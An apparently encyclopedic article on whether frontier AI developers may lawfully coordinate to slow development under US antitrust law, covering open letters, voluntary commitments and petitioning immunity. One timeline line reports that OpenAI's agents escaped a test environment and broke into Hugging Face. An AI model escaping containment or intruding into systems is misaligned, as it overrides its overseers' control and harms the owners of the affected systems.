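# Industry coordination on the pace of AI development: precedents and their legal status

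## What coordination on pace means, and the law it meets

Industry coordination on the pace of AI development means any attempt by competing frontier developers to jointly slow their most advanced work. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. In the United States they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Since 2023 frontier developers have made safety promises to governments and set up industry bodies, while outsiders have repeatedly asked them to stop development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other.

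These companies are also rivals, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree to do. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar prohibition, and neither provision has an exception for AI safety.

The case for an agreement is that a developer that slows down alone may lose ground. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a collective action problem in which all the laboratories might be better off slowing down, but each may keep going because it thinks itself more careful than its competitors. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation it thought necessary, and that it expected to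 slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A month later 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

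*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down alone at any time, and Anthropic has done so on a small scale. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on techtrenches.dev, is more skeptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post also quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, which warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and Amodei, who wrote in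 October that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

Those delays are short compared with what Amodei hopes to get from coordination. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. No developer has offered to delay that long on its own.

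### Pacing, pausing and joint safety work

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development or release of more capable models without stopping it. A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, such as training models above a stated capability. Amodei makes much the same distinction. Under pacing, as he describes it, companies keep training models but take adequate time to align them (make them behave as their developers intend) and to safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. In June 2026 his company, Anthropic, wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, but in November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

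Developers could pace their work at several points. The law firm Holland & Knight reads Amodei's September proposal as covering limits on training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. It also describes capability checkpoints. For example, a developer whose model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would have to obtain specified safety certifications before proceeding. Anthropic says a pause needs terms for what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

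In joint safety work, by contrast, competitors may fund research together, run common tests or warn each other about weaknesses, but each company still decides for itself when to train and when to release. Holland & Knight expect a court to see a large difference between a promise to slow capability development collectively and a promise to invest in safety research while setting timelines independently. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a policy statement on a related subject, the exchange of information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a useful model for sharing technical data on threats and vulnerabilities, but says it does not necessarily settle questions about coordination on development pace or release timing.

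Even technical cooperation attracts some official attention. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese actors from replicating their technology. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, would not discuss that arrangement but said his staff monitored the area.

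Safety work and pacing can also overlap. A capability checkpoint is a safety standard in form, but it delays any model that fails. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories should have emphasized the joint development of safety protocols, with slower releases as merely a consequence. Whether a court would accept that framing depends on what the companies actually promised each other.

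### What a Section 1 claim requires

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements that involve more than one independent firm. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1. Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, therefore count as one actor, and Section 1 does not cover a decision between them to hold back a model. An agreement between Google and OpenAI would meet the requirement because they are separate firms.

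Section 1 applies only if the firms have agreed. It covers every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy", which includes an unwritten understanding as well as a signed document. A company that delays a model on its own judgment has agreed with nobody, so Felstead sees little antitrust concern in purely voluntary pausing. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that even the subscribers who sued those four companies in September do not mind each one deciding individually to slow down. Rivals also have no agreement if they act alike only because each watches the others, which lawyers call conscious parallelism.

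The agreement must also restrain trade unreasonably. The statute refers to "every" restraint, but nearly all commercial contracts restrain somebody, and the Supreme Court has long confined the prohibition to unreasonable ones. Courts use one of two tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, a court holds certain kinds of agreement illegal without hearing their justification or measuring their effects. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or restrict output, which means limiting what they make, develop or sell. The leading case is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940).

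Under the rule of reason, a court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described three steps. First, the plaintiff shows a substantial harm to competition. The defendant then offers a pro-competitive justification. Finally, the plaintiff may show that less restrictive means would have achieved the same benefit.

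Holland & Knight considers the choice of legal test decisive for an agreement to slow AI development, because a bare promise between competitors to pause risks being held illegal per se, however good their motives.

### Who can sue, and for what

The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act through civil and criminal cases. In a civil case, it asks a judge to end the unlawful conduct. A criminal violation is a felony, punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $100 million for a company, or up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. In practice, the department reserves criminal charges for plain cartel conduct such as price fixing and bid rigging.

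The FTC has no criminal powers. It acts under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair methods of competition. Courts have read that section as covering conduct that violates the Sherman Act. The FTC's usual remedy is an order to stop the conduct.

State attorneys general can ask a federal court for an injunction. A 1976 amendment to the Clayton Act, the federal statute that governs private antitrust suits, also lets them recover treble damages (three times the proven loss) for people who live in their state. Most states also have their own antitrust statutes.

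Private plaintiffs can also claim treble damages, plus their legal fees, if the violation injured their business or property. A customer who proved a $20 loss would recover $60, and a class action multiplies that sum by the number of customers in the class. The subscribers in the September case, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, argue that slower development reduces the value of what they pay for.

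The Justice Department's decision not to bring a case does not protect companies from suits by states or private plaintiffs. The decision covers only the department's own enforcement and does not change Section 1. Congress gave states and injured customers separate rights to sue, which the department cannot waive. The same limit applies to a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

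A recent example is the monopoly case against Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. The Justice Department settled in early 2026, but a group of states continued the case, and in April a federal jury found that Live Nation had broken the law, Semafor reported. An AI developer's lawyers would have the same risk in mind. According to Felstead, an AI company's general counsel has to consider years of litigation, treble damages, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal enforcers choose not to, before approving a joint pause. Only Congress could remove all of these risks at once.

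### The forms of coordination

Proposals and precedents for slowing AI development take six forms. The main legal difference among them is whether competitors have promised anything to one another, which is not always obvious from the document. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising internal controls and outside auditing that no statute requires. On 3 December officials met the signatories to discuss implementation and set deadlines, including 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company has made its promise to the government, but the promises are less clearly separate when the companies accept common dates. The deadlines Reuters lists concern controls and audits, and none sets how fast a company may develop its models.

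No statute yet authorises AI developers to slow down together. Developers have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them do so, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt in the Senate to legislate an exemption. As of mid-October, Congress had not passed any federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

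| Form | Who promises what to whom | Have rivals agreed with one another? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public call | Signatories ask companies or governments to slow or stop development; no company promises anything | No | The open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause |
| Commitment to a government | Each company promises a government something about its own conduct | Not on its face, though several may sign the same text | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 |
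| Industry body | Member companies undertake to one another to support joint safety work | Yes on the joint work, but not on each member's timetable | The Frontier Model Forum, which dates from 2023 |
| One company's own decision | A company limits its own work and may tell the public; it can change its mind | No | Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, 2026 |
| Private agreement | Competitors promise one another to slow or stop, and no law requires or authorises it | Yes, on pace itself | None that a court has found; the subscribers' lawsuit alleges one |
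| Agreement authorised by law | Competitors promise one another to slow or stop, and a statute shields them from liability | Yes, with legal protection | None; Gold reports an attempt to create an exemption |

### Main events, March 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
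- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- 10 July 2025: The European Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute releases a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
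- 4 June 2026: Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.
- July 2026: Employees of frontier developers publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his first pacing essay, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind respond in agreement the same day.
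- 17 September 2026: Semafor reports the senators' attempt to add an antitrust exemption to the defence bill.
- 18 September 2026: Subscribers sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and six technology companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 16 October 2026: Politico reports that Anthropic has been pitching a draft AI safety bill to members of Congress.
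- 12 November 2026: Four nonprofits ask a California court to stop five companies from developing new models, as described in Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.
- 16 November 2026: A judge has refused to separate SpaceXAI from the subscribers' case, reports Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei discloses Anthropic's pretraining delay and proposes federal legislation on pace.
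- 3 December 2026: US officials and the Accord's signatories set dates for auditors and internal controls.

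## Public calls for a pause

Anyone may publish an open letter asking AI companies to slow down. The letter does not restrain trade, and the companies remain free to ignore it. The legal risk begins when competitors respond together, and it depends largely on whether they ask a government to act or stop work themselves. Five prominent calls since 2023 differ on whether governments or the companies themselves should act.

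| Call | Request | Addressee | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months or more without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories did not act quickly | Individuals, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody in particular | Individuals, including the heads of those three laboratories |
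| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | Nobody by name, though only governments can prohibit | Individuals |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Support for international work on tools for slowing down | The US government | Employees of frontier developers; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies |
| State legislators' statement, September 2026 | A pacing framework that the laboratories negotiate among themselves | Frontier developers | Five state legislators |

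### The March 2023 letter

The first call, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), appeared in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly.

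The request covered only training, so companies could go on selling existing products and doing other research. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would jointly write safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The signatories also wanted governments to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm. The letter combined a request that competitors act together with requests to governments, and antitrust law treats the two very differently.

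OpenAI raised the possibility of an agreement between developers on pace before the Future of Life Institute asked for one. The company wrote that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" for new models. Soon afterwards, the institute's open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", quoted this in support of its case and said that point had come.

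Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the open letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). No one else saw the letter before it was finished. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check them. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the launch that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented.

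### Why no laboratory paused

No laboratory paused. In May 2023, within the six months, Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a New York Times podcast that he did not see how a pause could work without governments. Sam Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI was therefore already holding off on some of the work that worried the signatories, but it had not committed to continuing to do so.

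Critics outside the laboratories disagreed with the letter for different reasons. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning research team, thought that only governments could stop every team from building larger models, and that a government pause would be anti-competitive and bad innovation policy. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that a six-month delay would benefit China. The researchers Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose work the letter cites in its first footnote, objected that it focused on hypothetical future systems and neglected harm that companies were already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

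The institute answered several of these points. It thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It accepted that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no precise meaning, but suggested limiting the computation used in a training run, which most researchers considered a good proxy for a model's power. It saw no conflict between working on present harms and working on future ones.

The institute's answer about competition matters most for antitrust. It believed that the laboratories would like to pause but felt pressure to continue, and that "a public commitment to a pause by all labs" would relieve the pressure. This is probably right, but only if each laboratory can rely on the others' commitments. A court would look for that mutual reliance when deciding whether rivals had agreed with one another.

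Felstead similarly thinks the letter "changed nothing" because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. The institute, by contrast, was within days pointing to intense media coverage and to UNESCO, which had used the letter to press member states for faster progress on its AI ethics principles. In September 2023 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told the Guardian that he considered the letter a success even without a pause, and cited hearings in the US Senate and Britain's plans for a global AI summit. He also said that corporate leaders had told him privately that they wanted to pause but felt trapped in a race. There is no evidence that the letter delayed a training run. It may well have contributed to the political attention, although the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have drawn much of it anyway.

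### Extinction and superintelligence

On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It was much easier to sign than the previous call because it did not ask any company to stop anything or give governments a specific task.

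Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, though none of them had signed the pause letter. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Microsoft executives were among them, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Meta's leaders had not signed.

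The center wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The signatures addressed a small part of the coordination problem, because each chief executive now knew that his main rivals shared his concern. But the signers shared an opinion about danger without promising to do anything about it, so the signatures alone could not amount to an agreement under Section 1. Nobody could tell from them whether a worried rival would actually stop, and all three companies went on to train more powerful models.

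In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, this one calling for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would remain until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, among the initial signatories. By late 2026 the institute's website showed 134,015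 signatures.

Signatories disagreed about whether they had called for a ban. One wrote in Asia Times that the text was an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. Russell, another signatory, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text, because it calls for a prohibition until certain conditions are met, and that prohibition would be permanent if nobody could meet them.

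In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Congress has not banned superintelligence, and the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence remain free to build it.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, published by AI company employees on 28 July 2026, asked for less than earlier campaigns had and had more support inside the companies. It asked only for US government support in developing tools that would make a slowdown possible later. As Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, it did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

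Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter were anonymous. The total had risen to 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories were still a small minority of the companies' staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed. He found SpaceXAI conspicuously absent.

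The signatories wanted different things. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Such voluntary coordination would be legally riskier than the letter's request, because competitors would be negotiating with each other rather than only petitioning a government. Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed while warning that a coordinated slowdown "comes with a host of eg antitrust issues".

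Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government alongside other laboratories. Employees who sign a letter ordinarily speak only for themselves, so these endorsements are stronger evidence of what the companies want. But both companies were supporting a request to the government, and neither promised to slow down. Axios reported that Altman also discussed the need for pacing in person with White House officials.

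Some critics thought the letter was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" obscured the danger the signatories had in mind. Others saw the letter as a first step toward international tyranny or suspected a commercial motive. In September, Amodei's first pacing essay went beyond the letter by proposing that companies coordinate on pace. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

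### Petitioning immunity

Petitioning immunity, also called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine after two Supreme Court cases, protects competitors who jointly ask a government to restrict their industry.

The first was a fight between railroads and truckers over long-distance freight. In the 1950s a group of eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking business. The firm disguised much of its material as the views of independent citizens' groups. The campaign helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. Forty-one truck operators and their trade association sued under the Sherman Act and won in the lower courts.

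The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the Sherman Act covers private restraints of trade. If a valid law restrains trade, the government has made that choice and nobody has violated the Act. He concluded that people may also join together to ask for such a law. Such lobbying bears little resemblance to an ordinary antitrust conspiracy, in which the participants "jointly give up their trade freedom" or take away someone else's.

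Black also reasoned that elected officials cannot represent people who are not allowed to tell them what they want, and that a contrary reading of the Act would raise constitutional questions about the right to petition. The railroads' wish to destroy their competitors did not change the outcome. The Court made an exception for sham campaigns, which pretend to seek government action but are really direct attacks on a competitor.

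*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to lobbying of executive officials. A small coal company claimed that the miners' union and the large operators had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to require suppliers of a federal power agency to pay a minimum wage that smaller companies could not afford. The Court held that joint efforts to influence officials do not violate the antitrust laws, even if they are intended to eliminate competition. It did not extend this protection to an alleged private deal in which the union would impose the large operators' wage scale on their smaller rivals.

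*Pacing the Frontier* falls well within this doctrine because its signatories asked the federal government to act. According to Fortune, the subscribers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 do not object to the companies' asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. The doctrine protects companies from liability for the request itself, but the Supreme Court noted in *Pennington* that a court can still consider protected lobbying as evidence of what companies intended in their other conduct.

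### When the stoppage is the restraint

The limit of the doctrine comes from a case about a strike by lawyers. In 1983, about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C. earned most of their income by defending poor people in criminal cases. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it, rates set in 1970. They lobbied for at least $35, and the mayor was sympathetic but said there was no money.

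The lawyers then signed a petition saying they would take no new cases without a substantial raise. About 90% of the regulars stopped on 6 September. Within ten days officials believed that the criminal justice system was close to collapse, and on 20 September the city council unanimously raised the rate to $35. The lawyers went back to work the next day.

The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the lawyers' association and four of its officers. An administrative law judge found that the facts in the complaint were true but recommended dismissal, partly because better pay would attract more lawyers and improve the defence of poor clients. The Commission disagreed and held the boycott illegal per se. It estimated the cost to the city at $4 million to $5 million a year.

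In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Commission's finding. The lawyers had the right to publicize their cause and lobby the city, but they had also agreed to withhold their services, which the Court called a naked restraint of price and output. The restraint in *Noerr* would have come from the law the railroads requested, whereas the lawyers imposed theirs themselves. Their restraint would have done the city the same harm during those two weeks even if the council had passed nothing.

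The Court also rejected two other defences that an AI company might raise. On the first, public benefit, it held that the lawyers' social justifications did not make the restraint "any less unlawful".

The lawyers' other defence was free speech. The Court had protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), but the lawyers wanted an economic advantage for themselves. Their boycott did send a political message, but so does nearly every joint refusal to deal, and the Court would not make an exception that wide. Three justices dissented in part on this point. Like the court of appeals, they would have required the Commission to prove that a boycott with a political message involved market power.

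### A pause in April 2023

Suppose that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had met in April 2023 and agreed, as the letter asked, to train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 until October and to have auditors check that they complied. Suppose they had also announced the pause publicly and cited the letter as their reason. Would the letter have protected them from legal liability?

Petitioning immunity would almost certainly not protect laboratories that agreed to pause in response to the open letter. The immunity protects people who ask a government to act, whereas the laboratories would be accepting an invitation from a nonprofit, which has no power to authorize a restraint of trade however many people sign its letter. The letter did ask governments for a moratorium, but only if the laboratories failed to arrange a pause themselves. The immunity would protect the signatories who made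 that request, but not an agreement among laboratories that made government action unnecessary.

The laboratories might argue that their pause was itself a political message to Congress about the danger of AI, but *Trial Lawyers* makes this argument difficult. The laboratories would be competitors sending that message by jointly withholding their most advanced work for six months, and customers would lose that work whether or not Congress responded. The pause's short duration would not help much either, since the lawyers' boycott lasted about two weeks and was still held unlawful.

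The laboratories would have a better argument about motive than the lawyers, who wanted more money. They would say that they wanted to prevent a catastrophe and expected to lose revenue. But they might also have benefited, since all of them would have postponed the cost of a larger training run, and Google and Anthropic would have gained time to catch up with GPT-4. They would also be competitors limiting their own supply, unlike the boycotters in *Claiborne Hardware*, who were citizens seeking equal rights. Even the dissenters' approach in *Trial Lawyers* might not have saved the laboratories, because a plaintiff would try to prove market power with the same point the Future of Life Institute made in defending its proposal, that only "a very small pool of actors" could train such systems.

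The laboratories would not necessarily lose the case without immunity. They could still ask a court to apply the rule of reason, perhaps because the pause served a joint project to write safety protocols. The letter would help that argument only as evidence of why they acted.

Small changes to the example would change the legal result. If OpenAI had read the letter and decided alone to postpone its next model, there would have been no agreement and therefore no violation. The three companies could also have kept training and jointly asked Congress for a six-month moratorium. *Noerr* would have protected that request even if they hoped the law would hurt smaller rivals. If Congress had then passed the moratorium, the government would have imposed the restraint.

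The result changes again if the companies stop work to pressure Congress. An announcement that none of them would train a new model until Congress passed a safety law would closely resemble the lawyers' petition. The companies could lobby for the law, but they could not agree to withhold their work until they got it.

By September 2026 public officials were asking for something close to the April 2023 agreement. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier developers to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the developers would negotiate jointly and independent third parties would verify. The five legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, wanted the developers to act first because AI was advancing faster than governments could respond, but they did not consider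 the framework a replacement for government action.

A published invitation from five legislators may make a lawsuit politically awkward, but it does not have the force of a statute. The administrative law judge in *Trial Lawyers* had concluded that the city supported the boycott. The Federal Trade Commission found that the record did not show this, and added that such support would not have excused the lawyers anyway.

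## Voluntary commitments made to governments

Since 2023, frontier developers have made governments several promises that no statute required, mostly about testing, security and disclosure. They have also twice promised to stop work on a model under certain conditions. Sixteen companies made that promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and most of the large Western developers repeated it when they signed the European Union's code of practice in 2025.

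| Commitment | Companies | Main promises | Does it touch pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven at first, sixteen by July 2024 | Testing, security and public information | Only through the time that testing takes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen at first | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | Yes: no development or deployment if risks stay above the company's own thresholds |
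| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Most large Western developers, but not Meta | Ways to comply with the EU's AI Act | Yes: work proceeds only if the company finds the risks acceptable, and a regulator can challenge that finding |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Frontier developers and several Indian companies | Data on how people use AI, and testing in more languages | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |

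### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The full text appears in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). The companies promised to red-team models before major releases, meaning that their own staff and outside experts would attack a model to find dangers, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or to copy itself. They would also protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers learned in training, which a thief could use to run the model) and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Other commitments covered labels for AI-generated images and audio, public reports on each model's abilities and limits, and research on social risks.

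None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop its models. The companies promised to test new models but did not say what test result would stop a release. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then available. Four months earlier, the pause letter had asked laboratories not to train such models.

The most important of the eight promises for competition law was to join a forum where the companies could share information on "advances in frontier capabilities" as well as on risks. A developer that knows how close its rivals are to their next model can adjust its own pace, even if the rivals disclosed the information for safety reasons. Four of the companies announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after making the promises.

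Eight more companies signed in September 2023, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

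The first seven companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026), but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments, which remain nominally in place. There is still no federal AI law to replace them.

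### The promise made at Seoul

The Seoul signatories came from more countries. They included the main American developers, as well as Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in the AI policy database AGORA, each company commits to publish and follow a safety framework. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, checks how close its models are to those thresholds, and explains what safeguards it would apply. It continues to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no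 safeguards can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

A developer might decide, for example, that it could not tolerate a model that enables a novice to make a known biological weapon. If tests show that its new model comes close to doing so, the developer can train the model to refuse such requests, monitor users and tighten security around the weights. It can release the model if it concludes that these measures work. Otherwise, it has promised to withhold the model until the problem is solved, which might take a week or several years.

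This is a conditional promise about pace. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, welcomed the companies' commitment to halt their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. But the company that wants to release the model also chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Governments and outside evaluators may advise it. The text also allows a company to change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

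### Sixteen thresholds or one

Press reports did not always make clear who would set the thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine referred to "agreed-upon thresholds", which suggests a single set for all companies. The law firm Freshfields was more accurate in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, which described risks that each company itself would deem intolerable. Whether companies agree on thresholds or each set their own makes a large difference under Section 1.

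With separate thresholds, each company still decides for itself when to stop. If OpenAI's next model exceeds OpenAI's threshold, OpenAI has to hold it back, but Google can keep training and selling its models. Customers can buy Google's model if they want more capability, or compare the two frameworks and choose the stricter company if they prefer caution. The developers therefore compete on safety as well as capability, and no company has given a rival control over its output.

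If developers shared one threshold, they would all stop at the same point. Customers could not buy a more capable model from anyone, and no developer could gain by being the first to find a safer way past the threshold unless the agreement allowed it. A plaintiff would call this an output restriction. The companies would reply that they had only adopted a technical standard. That defence would be much stronger if each company were free to ignore the standard, but then the standard would not reliably slow anyone down.

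The sixteen companies signed the same text, in which each agreed to write a framework and keep to it. A plaintiff could call this an agreement among them, but it is a weak basis for an antitrust claim because the text does not fix any company's output, and each signatory can set its threshold as high as it likes. For the same reasons, the text does little to solve the collective action problem.

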